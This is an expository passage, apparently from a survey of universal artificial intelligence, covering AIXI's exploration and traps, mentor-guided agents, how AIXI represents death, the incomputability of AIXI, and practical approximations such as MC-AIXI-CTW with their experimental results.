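For each $k$ from 0 to $m-1$, Mentee takes the information $V_{m,k}$ that it expected, $k$ cycles ago, to gain from $m$ cycles under the mentor's control. It multiplies this by $\eta/m$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant, and caps the result at 1. $G_m$ is the average of these results. The weights $\frac{1}{m(m+1)}$ add up to 1, so $\beta$ is never more than 1. The rule closely resembles Inq's, except that Mentee estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor rather than from following the most informative plan.

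Cohen and colleagues prove two results for agents with a bounded horizon. First, $\beta$ goes to zero, so Mentee needs its mentor less and less. Second, with probability one, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\;\bigl(V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr)\;\ge\;0 ,$$

where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ is the mentor's. The proof requires that Mentee's priors have finite entropy and give some weight to the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. As with Inq, there is then only a finite amount to learn. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict the results of the mentor's policy almost correctly, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

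An agent that always deferred to the mentor would trivially match it but could never do better, and would take up all of the mentor's time. Suppose arm A of a slot machine always pays 0.5, arm B always pays 1, and the mentor pulls B a tenth of the time, earning 0.55 per cycle on average. Mentee will eventually see B pay and can then pull it every time. If the mentor always pulls A, Mentee may never find out about B, but the theorem still holds because Mentee matches the mentor.

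Mentee can still destroy itself, because when it acts on its own beliefs it may generalise badly and do something fatal that it didn't recognise as a risk. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe, provided that the mentor is. They also discuss proposals in which a human blocks dangerous actions, which they consider better if the human can recognise the danger, because blocking interferes less with the agent. But a human may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to see that it is dangerous.

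The test of Mentee used a 10×10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while an agent that entered a trap received −30 in every later cycle. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, so an agent that entered ten unknown cells had about an 11% chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

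Mentee earned more on average over 20 runs than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in only about 7% of the cycles. By design, the mentor's knowledge of the traps gave Mentee a large advantage. Cohen and colleagues didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, so the experiment can't show whether AIXI's own caution would have been enough.

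### Whether AIXI's restraint is reasonable

Cohen and colleagues find AIXI's limited exploration reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. On this view, Orseau's proof that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal is no longer much of an objection, because it would be dangerous for AIXI to be asymptotically optimal.

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle and finds an unopened door. Opening it leads to a reward of 1 per cycle forever with probability $p$, and 0 forever otherwise. The expected reward from opening the door is $p$ per cycle, so a Bayes-optimal agent opens it only if $p$ is above 0.5, whatever its discount factor. In the earlier slot machine example, a failed trial lost only one cycle's reward, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 needed only about a 1% chance of success to justify a trial. A Bayes-optimal agent takes into account whether it can undo a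 mistake, while forced exploration does not.

But AIXI's $p$ depends on the choice of universal machine. One machine might make $p$ 0.8, so that the agent opens the door, and another might make it 0.2, so that the agent leaves the door shut. Both agents are Bayes-optimal, even though at most one is right about the door.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI reckless as well as timid. Leike and Hutter's construction works for any computable policy that the agent expects to bring some reward, including one that pulls every lever it finds, so we can't tell from Bayes-optimality alone how much restraint is right. AIXI can also stop exploring even when exploring is safe, as it did with the second arm of the slot machine, so its restraint isn't always a response to danger.

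Guidance from others can make the choice less severe. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic. A child may break an arm but not her neck, and by the time she is on her own, she should be able to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try. A Bayes-optimal agent could also benefit from this kind of upbringing, but it would still need a prior that lets it draw the right lessons.

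### How AIXI represents its own end

So far, traps have been places where the agent goes on receiving percepts but can earn little. AIXI's mixture can also represent an environment that stops responding altogether. Some of the programs in its class may run forever without printing another percept, and no algorithm can identify all of them and remove them. After a given history and action, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may therefore add up to only 0.97, for example. The missing probability is

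$$L_{\xi}(h_{<t}a_t) \;=\; 1 - \sum_{e_t}\xi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),$$

which is 0.03 in this case.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this number as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. The agent chooses each action after receiving a percept, so if no percept arrives, it can't act again. They prove that, for a value-maximising agent, an environment that may end is equivalent to one that may send the agent to a state with a reward of 0 forever. AIXI therefore treats death as a trap, even though its definition doesn't mention death.

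Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but it can if the environment may end, because the value of death stays at 0 while the other values change. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.3 at every step forever and another ends the environment immediately. The agent chooses the first. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the first action gives −0.7 at every step and the second is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

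"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests giving an agent negative rewards as a safety device. Once it was competent enough, the agent would have a reason to destroy itself instead of making itself ever more intelligent. The paper acknowledges that such an agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be hard.

The definition of value also matters. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Hutter's older formula for an infinite horizon counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike gives an example where one action earns a reward of 1 but ends the environment. Under the older formula, this action is worth nothing, so the agent would prefer any action that earned a tiny reward and let it live. The newer formula counts the reward received before the environment ends.

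### How survival changes AIXI's beliefs

AIXI can never observe its own death, so its evidence about danger is biased toward safety. Suppose it considers two environments equally likely. In one, it has a 10% chance of dying in each cycle. The other is the same except that it never dies. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. After 20 cycles, it gives that environment a probability of about 11%, and after 50 cycles about 0.5%. If the dangerous environment is the real one, the chance of dying in the next cycle is still 10%.

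Martin and colleagues prove that, in the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it takes goes to zero, whatever the real risk is. Its beliefs about risks it avoids don't change this way. If AIXI never jumps off a cliff, it gets the same percepts whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so the relative weights it gives those two environments stay the same. AIXI can become sure that it will never die on its present course while still believing that a jump would kill it.

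Early exploration is more dangerous than it looks because an agent that takes a deadly risk several times and survives by luck becomes more willing to take it again. Only the fatal outcome could correct its confidence, and the agent would not survive to learn from it.

### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the missing probability may represent ignorance rather than death. On this reading, if the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has no prediction for the remaining 3%, and anything could happen. Its beliefs then form a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions, with one for each way of dividing the missing 3% among the possible futures.

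To rank policies, Wyeth and Hutter give each one a value using the Choquet integral, which here is the policy's expected reward under the least favourable distribution in this set. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value.

They prove that the two readings give every policy the same value if rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst outcome for an agent that survives is then to earn 0 forever, which has the same value as death. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so its choices don't depend on the reading. This supports a remark by Leike and Hutter, who called the missing probability a technical trick and said that its interpretation doesn't matter.

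With other rewards, the readings can lead to different choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table compares always taking the safe action with always taking the risky one, first with the original rewards and then after subtracting 1 or 2 from both rewards. It also includes *normalisation*, which scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1.

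| Treatment of missing probability | Rewards 1 and 2 | Rewards 0 and 1 | Rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | safe 1, risky 2/3 | safe 0, risky 1/3 | safe −1, risky 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | safe 1, risky 4/3 | safe 0, risky 1/3 | safe −1, risky −2/3 |
| Normalised away | safe 1, risky 2 | safe 0, risky 1 | safe −1, risky 0 |

With the original rewards, an agent that treats the missing probability as death avoids the risk, while an agent that treats it as ignorance takes the risk because even in the worst case it expects to earn 1 in every later cycle. When the rewards are 0 and 1, the first two rows match, as the theorem implies. Subtracting a constant from the rewards changes the choice only for the agent that treats the missing probability as death.

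In this example, the agent is therefore bolder under the ignorance reading, although it always assumes the worst. With negative rewards, that reading can make it more cautious. If every reward lies between −1 and 0, an agent that reads the missing probability as death treats it as the best possible outcome, while under the ignorance reading the agent assumes it means a reward of −1 forever.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still treats missing probability as the chance that the sequence of percepts ends. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's real chance of dying, and Wyeth repeats in a post about the paper, *AIXI with general utility functions*, that nobody has sufficiently justified this reading. A program that stops printing may just be a poor model of a world that carries on. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance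 alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the probabilities instead. But an agent that normalised them would ignore any real chance of the environment ending, as the last row of the table shows.

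## Computable approximations of AIXI and their results

No computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues call this the "big crux" of the theory, and it applies to the matching measure of intelligence too. A working agent has to replace parts of AIXI with substitutes that need less computation. How closely such an agent can approximate AIXI depends on how incomputable AIXI is, because a program can approximate some incomputable quantities but not others.

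### Why no program computes AIXI

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine defines its prior. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then run a version of the hostile environment that defeats computable agents. This version would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the agent first does something else. The environment would be computable, so AIXI's prior would give it some weight, say 1/1,000.

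AIXI would receive no reward here, so by on-policy convergence its estimate of its own value would approach 0. But as in the proof of Orseau's theorem, the weight of the true environment ensures that AIXI would value a departure at 1/1,000 or more, so the estimate can't fall below that. This contradiction shows that no program computes AIXI.

### Guesses that eventually settle

*Limit computability* is a weaker property than computability. An action is limit-computable if some program keeps printing guesses about it that eventually stop changing and are then correct, without any signal that they have stopped. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by printing "no", running the other program, and printing "yes" if it halts. The guess is eventually right, but a "no" might still change however long the program has been running.

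Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer couldn't approximate it even with unlimited time, and the ideal would be useless as a guide to practice. Solomonoff's predictor is limit-computable. A program can run all other programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to its estimate of $M(x)$ whenever a program $p$ has printed $x$. To predict the next bit, it divides one such estimate by another. The quotient may rise and fall at first, but it converges.

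Hutter wrote in his first paper that AIXI's actions were also computable in the limit. Leike and Hutter found two obstacles, one of which is a tie between actions. Suppose green and red both have a value of exactly 0.5. A program's estimates might put green ahead at first, then red, then green again, and keep switching forever even as the difference shrinks. Either action would be fine, but the program's prediction of AIXI's action may never settle.

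The other obstacle is Hutter's older infinite-horizon formula, which counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. To apply it, a program would have to establish that an environment produces a percept in every later cycle, and it might have to wait indefinitely for each one.

Both obstacles disappear if we only require the agent to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. Such an agent can keep its current choice of action until another looks clearly better, so its guesses eventually stop changing. The newer formula also counts rewards that the agent receives before an environment ends. Because rewards are never negative, the estimates can only rise as they include more future cycles, so they converge.

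| Agent | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for a known computable environment that never ends | Compute it |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$, newer formula | Compute it in the limit, for every universal machine |
| AIXI exactly, newer formula | Compute it in the limit if it can also consult a device that answers questions about halting |
| AIXI within $\varepsilon$, older formula with an infinite horizon | Not even compute it in the limit, for some universal machines |

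The top row assumes computable discount weights, which let a program ignore everything beyond the effective horizon. The difficulty in computing AIXI therefore comes from its mixture of environments rather than from an infinite future by itself. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent ages, so Leike and Hutter don't regard it as a serious restriction.

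A limit-computable agent need not be computable. Leike and Hutter describe a universal machine that gives the greatest weight to an environment in which the agent sees a number $n$ and then chooses between two buttons. The green button gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The red button gives a reward of 1 forever if program number $n$ halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The values of the two buttons differ by at least 1/8, so an agent that always came within 1/9 of the best value would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

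These results concern AIXI, whose exploration is limited, but an agent that explores more isn't necessarily harder to compute. BayesExp, which explores for a whole horizon when it expects to learn enough, follows exactly optimal policies, which are generally not limit-computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* presents a modified version that is limit-computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

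### AIXItl: every short program with a time limit

A limit-computable agent may take arbitrarily long to settle on a single action. Hutter notes that convergence is extremely slow and of no direct practical use. He therefore defined a version, AIXI*tl*, that limits each program it runs to length $l$ and computing time $t$ per cycle.

Hutter assumes that some program can behave intelligently while spending a reasonable time on each decision, and he considers this assumption the basis of all work on artificial intelligence. AIXI*tl* is meant to do at least as well as any such program within its limits, even if nobody knows which program that is.

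*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) summarises how AIXI*tl* works. In each cycle, AIXI*tl* runs every program within its time and length limits and uses the output of the best one. A useless program could give the maximum as its own estimate of future reward, so AIXI*tl* ranks programs by provable lower bounds on their value. As a result, it can pass over a program that acts well if there is no proof that it does.

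Running roughly $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits for $t$ steps each takes about $2^l \cdot t$ steps per cycle. Doubling the time limit or allowing one more bit of program length doubles the number of steps. With $l = 100$, or about 13 characters of text, there are more than $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that could run a billion of them per second would need over 30 trillion years to choose one action.

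Veness and colleagues call such algorithms impractical in general, though they cite some successful applications of related methods. Brute force can also work in tiny domains. In 2006, Jan Poland and Hutter compared AIXI with another universal learner in repeated two-player games with two actions per player.

### MC-AIXI-CTW: a mixture that a computer can update

Veness and colleagues describe their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It keeps AIXI's basic structure but replaces the mixture of all environments with a much smaller mixture and replaces exact planning with random simulations.

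The smaller mixture consists of *prediction suffix trees*. Such a tree predicts the next bit of the history from the bits just before it. One tree might say "if the last bit was 1, the next is 1 with probability 0.2; if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, with probability 0.3; if they were both 0, with probability 0.9". The tree's shape determines how far back it looks in each case, and the agent learns the probabilities by counting. If a branch has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones so far, it gives the next bit a probability of

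$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

of being 1. After three ones and no zeros, this is 0.875.

The prior follows Occam's razor, as in AIXI. A tree whose shape takes $k$ bits to describe has weight $2^{-k}$. There are far too many trees to update one by one. Trees that use at most the last five bits come in 458,330 shapes, and the agent in the experiments used trees that went back 32 to 96 bits.

*Context tree weighting* (CTW) computes the whole mixture without listing the trees. It keeps one large tree with counts at every node. For each node $n$ it calculates

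$$P_n \;=\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_n \;+\; \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1} ,$$

where $\mathrm{KT}_n$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits seen at that node, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the nodes that look one bit further back. Half the weight goes to the hypothesis that looking further back is unnecessary, and half to the hypothesis that it helps. At the deepest level, $P_n$ is just $\mathrm{KT}_n$. The value at the root is exactly the probability of the data under the mixture of all the trees.

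Suppose the agent looks back at most one bit, and after an initial 0 it sees 1, 0, 1, 0. Without context, the counting rule gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. With one bit of context, the rule treats the bits that followed zeros (1, 1) separately from those that followed ones (0, 0). Each pair has probability 3/8, and these multiply to 9/64. The two trees started with equal weight, so the one that uses the last bit now has a weight of 6/7. The mixture gives the next bit a probability of 11/14, or about 79%, of being 1.

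A new bit changes only the nodes on one path through the large tree, so update time grows with the tree's depth but not with how long the agent has run. The agent uses the bits that encode its actions as context but doesn't count or predict them, so, as in AIXI, its own choices are not evidence. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced an earlier version that used a single tree for all the bits of a percept. The later version has a separate tree for each bit and performed as well or slightly better.

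This mixture learns well if the next percept depends only on a limited number of recent cycles and the rules governing it don't change. In such an environment, the total squared error of its predictions grows only as the logarithm of time if the trees look back far enough. Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward should approach the best possible if the environment is also ergodic, but they concede that this argument isn't completely rigorous.

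### Planning by simulation

AIXI's expectimax calculation considers every possible future, and their number grows exponentially with the horizon. MC-AIXI-CTW samples futures instead, using an algorithm called ρUCT. ρUCT is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in computer Go.

ρUCT builds a tree of possible futures that starts from the present history. Each simulation has four stages:

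1. It follows the existing tree from the present, choosing actions by the rule below and drawing percepts at random from the agent's mixture.
2. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree yet, it adds it.
3. It plays on from there with random actions up to the search horizon of $m$ cycles.
4. It adds up the rewards and uses them to update the average at every point it passed through.

When time runs out, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. With enough simulations, the result converges to that of expectimax over the same horizon.

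The rule for choosing actions inside the tree has to balance promising actions against those it has rarely tried. At a history $h$ that the search has visited $T(h)$ times, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}} .$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward after action $a$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest rewards, so the first term is a scaled average. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search tries the action more often.

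Suppose that after 100 simulations, green has a scaled average of 0.5 from 90 trials and red has 0.3 from 10. With $C=\sqrt2$, green scores 0.82 and red 1.26, so the next simulation tries red. Simulating a bad action wastes some computing time but loses no reward, because the action happens only in the agent's model.

The search can also account for the value of real information. During each simulation, the agent updates its mixture on the imagined percepts, so its later predictions reflect what it would have learned by then, as AIXI's would. It reverses these updates when the simulation ends. In principle, ρUCT can therefore recommend a real action because of what the agent would learn from it, without a separate exploration rule.

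### Why the agent also acts at random

In practice, Veness and colleagues had to add a rule for exploration. AIXI can plan for its whole remaining life, but computing limits meant MC-AIXI-CTW could plan only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so its planning favors an exploratory action only if the benefit arrives within that time.

In the earlier slot machine example, where arm A always pays 0.5 and arm B pays either 1 or nothing, an agent that looks $m$ cycles ahead without discounting tries B only if the chance that B pays exceeds $1/(m+1)$. That chance must exceed about 0.1% with a horizon of 1,000 cycles, almost 8% with a horizon of 12, and 20% with a horizon of 4. If the agent always looks the same distance ahead, waiting never gets it past this threshold.

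While learning, MC-AIXI-CTW took a random action in cycle $t$ with probability $\varepsilon\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a decay rate, not a discount factor. The starting probability $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.9 in every domain, so the agent acted almost entirely at random at first. In tic-tac-toe, which had the slowest decay, the probability of a random action was still about 61% after 500,000 cycles.

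This rule helps the agent avoid getting stuck early with a poor strategy, but it doesn't make the agent asymptotically optimal. The exploration probabilities add up to a finite number, about 90 random actions in the smallest maze and a million in tic-tac-toe, so the agent eventually stops exploring at random for good.

### What MC-AIXI-CTW learned

The experiments covered eight small problems and a version of the video game Pacman. The agent started each one with no knowledge of the rules. After various amounts of learning, Veness and colleagues switched off the random actions and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table shows the resources that brought the agent close to the optimum, and how well a simpler planner did with the same learned model. The simpler planner averages random simulations for each possible next action without building a tree.

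| Problem | Cycles of learning | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward | Simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
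| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The agent gets a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door after listening once gives an average reward of −6.5, but after listening twice and hearing the same answer, the average is 6.7. The agent therefore has to accept a penalty for information that becomes useful only two steps later.

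The extended version adds a chair, and the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. The simpler planner failed on this version, scoring about what an agent would get by listening forever. On most other problems, it did almost as well as the tree search. Veness and colleagues suspect that their modest set of tests required good models more than long plans.

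In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. Against a random move, all three choices earn 0 on average, but only scissors can lose to rock and so make the opponent's next move predictable. The best strategy is therefore to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper to beat the repeated rock. This earns 0.25 per round on average, which is what the agent scored. In Kuhn poker, the highest possible average against the agent's opponent is 1/18, or 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score of 0.06.

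Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with their own implementations of two older learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on all eight problems. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't handle tic-tac-toe, which has 19,683 possible observations. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its statistical tests took so long that it completed only 50,000 cycles in two days. U-Tree had no public reference version and was sensitive to its settings, so another implementation might have done better or worse.

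Pacman was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ states. The agent couldn't see the maze and received only 16 bits per cycle about nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. Each cycle took 26 bits to record, so trees that looked back 96 bits covered only the last three or four cycles. Nobody knows the best possible score in this version, but the agent improved with both experience and search time.

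Veness and colleagues say that their agent does badly if no moderately sized suffix tree predicts the environment well, and they considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. A full Bayesian treatment of exploration also takes too much computation unless the horizon is unrealistically short, so the agent needed random actions. They expected that harder problems might require a better solution.

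Random actions supplied most of the early data, and they could do no lasting harm because none of the problems contains a trap. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether AIXI's own way of exploring is good enough. The experiments do show that a Bayesian mixture that favors simplicity, combined with forward planning, could learn several quite different tasks on a workstation of around 2010.

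### The gridworld comparison of 2017

Until 2017, researchers had studied AIXI's more exploratory variants only in theory. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran several of them in small mazes. *AIXIjs* presents the accompanying software and further experiments.

The standard maze was a 10×10 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and could sense only whether there were walls next to it. It received a reward of −1 for each step onto an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile was a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 in each cycle, but it looked like any other empty tile. The best strategy was to find the dispenser and stay there, for an average reward of 75 per cycle. The mazes had no traps, so the agent lost only time and small amounts of reward by exploring.

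None of these agents used AIXI's universal prior. Aslanides and colleagues gave them one of two much smaller classes of environments:

- In the *location* model, the agent knows the whole maze and the dispenser's probability, but not where the dispenser is. This gives 100 hypotheses, one for each tile.
- In the *Dirichlet* model, the agent is also unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often they pay. It keeps separate beliefs about each tile, because listing all possible mazes would be hopeless. Even a 6×6 grid with only two kinds of tile has about 70 billion.

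All the agents planned with ρUCT, using 600 simulations per action and a horizon of six cycles. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. The discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 459 cycles. The six cycles the agents planned over account for only about 6% of the total discount weight.

AIXI did significantly better with the Dirichlet model, which assumes less and so gave the agent more to learn and more reason to explore. The agent sometimes left a dispenser to look for a better one, whereas with the location model it knew where the dispenser was after one reward and stayed there forever. With both models, it had effectively stopped exploring by about cycle 150. In a larger 20×20 maze, the agent explored much of the grid but settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one, as the theory allows.

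The knowledge-seeking agents behaved as their definitions suggest. With the location model, the agents that seek surprise stayed at the dispenser once they had found it, because its random payouts were the only remaining source of surprise. The agent that seeks information gain had nothing left to learn at that point and wandered at random. With the Dirichlet model, it explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it found the dispenser early, ignored it, and had discovered over 90% of the maze by cycle 440.

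### How short planning changed the agents' behaviour

Thompson sampling, which follows the best policy for a randomly drawn environment, did worse than AIXI in these mazes. Its average reward was low and varied widely between runs. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean and AIXI isn't, but that theorem assumes perfect planning and concerns the distant future. The experiments measured how fast short-sighted agents learned.

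With the location model, every environment that Thompson sampling can draw has the dispenser on one tile, and the best policy for that environment is to go there and wait. If the dispenser is actually on another tile, waiting for the rest of the period wastes time. The payout probability is 0.75, so a few cycles without a reward are already strong evidence that the dispenser is somewhere else.

The planner makes this worse because it simulates only six moves ahead, and at most 28 of the 100 tiles are that close to the starting corner. If Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis that places the dispenser further away, none of the simulations reaches a reward, and the agent has no useful plan. AIXI plans with all the hypotheses at once. As it rules out the tiles it has visited, the others become more likely, so it keeps moving through the maze.

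Thompson sampling needs less computation per simulation than an agent that plans with the whole mixture, because it plans with only one environment. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of ten cycles, the performance gap between them narrowed. Comparing the agents at an equal number of simulations therefore puts Thompson sampling at a disadvantage.

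A short planning horizon also hurt AIXI's performance. The agent did worse with a dispenser that always gave a reward than with one that gave a reward 75% of the time, although the reliable dispenser is easier to recognise. With the reliable dispenser, one visit to a tile without a reward rules out that tile as the dispenser's location. With the 75% dispenser, the same visit only reduces the tile's weight to a quarter. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the reliable dispenser quickly leaves the agent with only a few scattered hypotheses, which makes planning difficult with a short horizon.

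In mazes with a reliable dispenser, AIXI was clearly outperformed by a *minimum description length* agent, which acts on the simplest environment that the evidence hasn't ruled out. All 100 hypotheses were equally complex, so Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by position, with tiles near the start first. The minimum description length agent therefore searched nearby tiles thoroughly, while AIXI, which gave every tile equal weight, often went deeper into the maze too early. This advantage came from the ordering, and an ordering that began at the far corner might have reversed it.

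The study also describes BayesExp but reports no run of it. Aslanides and colleagues stress that all these algorithms are meant as models of rational behaviour, not as efficient learning programs. The results help show how the agents' choices differ, but each result depends on the planner and the environment class as well as on how the agent explores.

### Approximations since 2022

Between 2012 and 2014, Veness, Marc Bellemare and others extended the mixture to larger classes of models. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022), in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, took up a different idea, suggested for future work in the original paper on MC-AIXI-CTW. The trees in their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, can branch on any yes-or-no question about the whole history, such as whether the number of infections has risen for three days in a row. One such question can detect an event from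 the distant past that a tree over the most recent bits would miss, and a designer can use the questions to supply background knowledge.

A mixture over every combination of questions from a large set would take too long to compute, so the agent first selects the useful questions. It looks for combinations of answers and actions that make a particular reward much more likely than usual. The threshold is lower for rare rewards, since the agent might otherwise ignore the events that matter most. The agent repeats the selection on many random subsets of the questions and keeps the questions that are informative often enough. It then applies context tree weighting to their answers and uses ρUCT to plan.

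Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large contact networks and report that the results support their design. They call the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time, but they also write that whether a *good* practical approximation exists was still an open problem twenty years after AIXI was introduced. Veness and colleagues had claimed to settle whether the theory could lead to practical algorithms at all, which is a weaker claim than that a good approximation exists.

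Φ-AIXI-CTW selects its questions once, at the start, and can't replace them if they turn out to be the wrong ones. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) extends the agent to a setting where new knowledge can arrive while it is running. This addresses a weakness that more exploration alone couldn't fix, because an agent can't learn from a trial if its model can't represent the result.

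*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes practical approximation of AIXI as still an open research topic and cites MC-AIXI-CTW as its example. Kim and Lee were still comparing AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW in 2026.

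## Whether the approximations amount to general intelligence

Hutter wrote in 2012 that MC-AIXI-CTW's results in games such as Kuhn poker and Pacman were "finally muting earlier critique" that his theory was only a theory. He called them just the beginning, and thought a variant of the program could probably learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error alone.

The results do show that AIXI can lead to working programs. But Hutter defined general intelligence in the same article as the ability to solve a wide range of problems that people think require human-level intelligence, and poker with three cards falls well short of that. Critics doubt that any approximation of this kind will get there. Their argument has four premises:

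- AIXI's guarantees belong to its full mixture of environments, and an approximation loses them when it uses a smaller class.
- The cost of an approximation grows too fast as environments become richer.
- The theory gives a limited agent no rule for exploring, so its designers have to add one by hand.
- Whatever makes an approximation work comes from ideas outside AIXI.

### What a smaller class of models loses

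The suffix trees in MC-AIXI-CTW used at most the previous 96 bits. Consider a sequence of 1s separated by gaps of one 0, then two 0s, then three, and so on. A short program prints this sequence, so Solomonoff's predictor makes at most as many errors on it as the program has bits. Once the gaps exceed 96 bits, the 96 bits before each 1 are all 0s, and the tree predictor can't predict when the next 1 will come. It makes about 1,300 errors in the first million bits and another in every later gap.

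Veness has said that more computing power would improve the program's mixture but never bring it anywhere near the full power of Solomonoff induction.

Defenders can reply that Bayes-optimality and on-policy convergence don't require a large class of environments, only one that contains the true environment. The theorem about ergodic environments shows that in some small classes, a Bayes-optimal agent can even achieve more than AIXI does in the full class. But defenders who reply this way keep the guarantees by limiting the environments they cover, and so concede the critics' point about generality.

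Enlarging the class can't fully solve the problem while the agent remains computable. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a 2018 finding by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. A program can run the approximation and always print the bit it gives the lower probability, which produces a sequence the approximation never learns to predict.

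### Good on average, bad in rare environments

A computable predictor might still come close enough for practical purposes. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much a nearly correct predictor can be trusted. They measure its distance from the exact mixture $\xi$ by the average number of extra bits it needs to encode a sequence drawn from $\xi$. If this number is at most $\eta$, then in an environment with prior weight $w$ the predictor's total squared error is at most

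$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term is close to the bound for the exact mixture. The second comes from the approximation and doubles with each extra bit of complexity. The table shows the bounds for $\eta = 0.001$.

| Prior weight of the environment | Error bound, exact mixture | Error bound, approximation |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 7 | 12 |
| $2^{-20}$ | 14 | about 1,170 |
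| $2^{-30}$ | 21 | about 1,180,000 |

If we instead average over all environments according to the prior, the approximation adds at most 0.0007 to the error.

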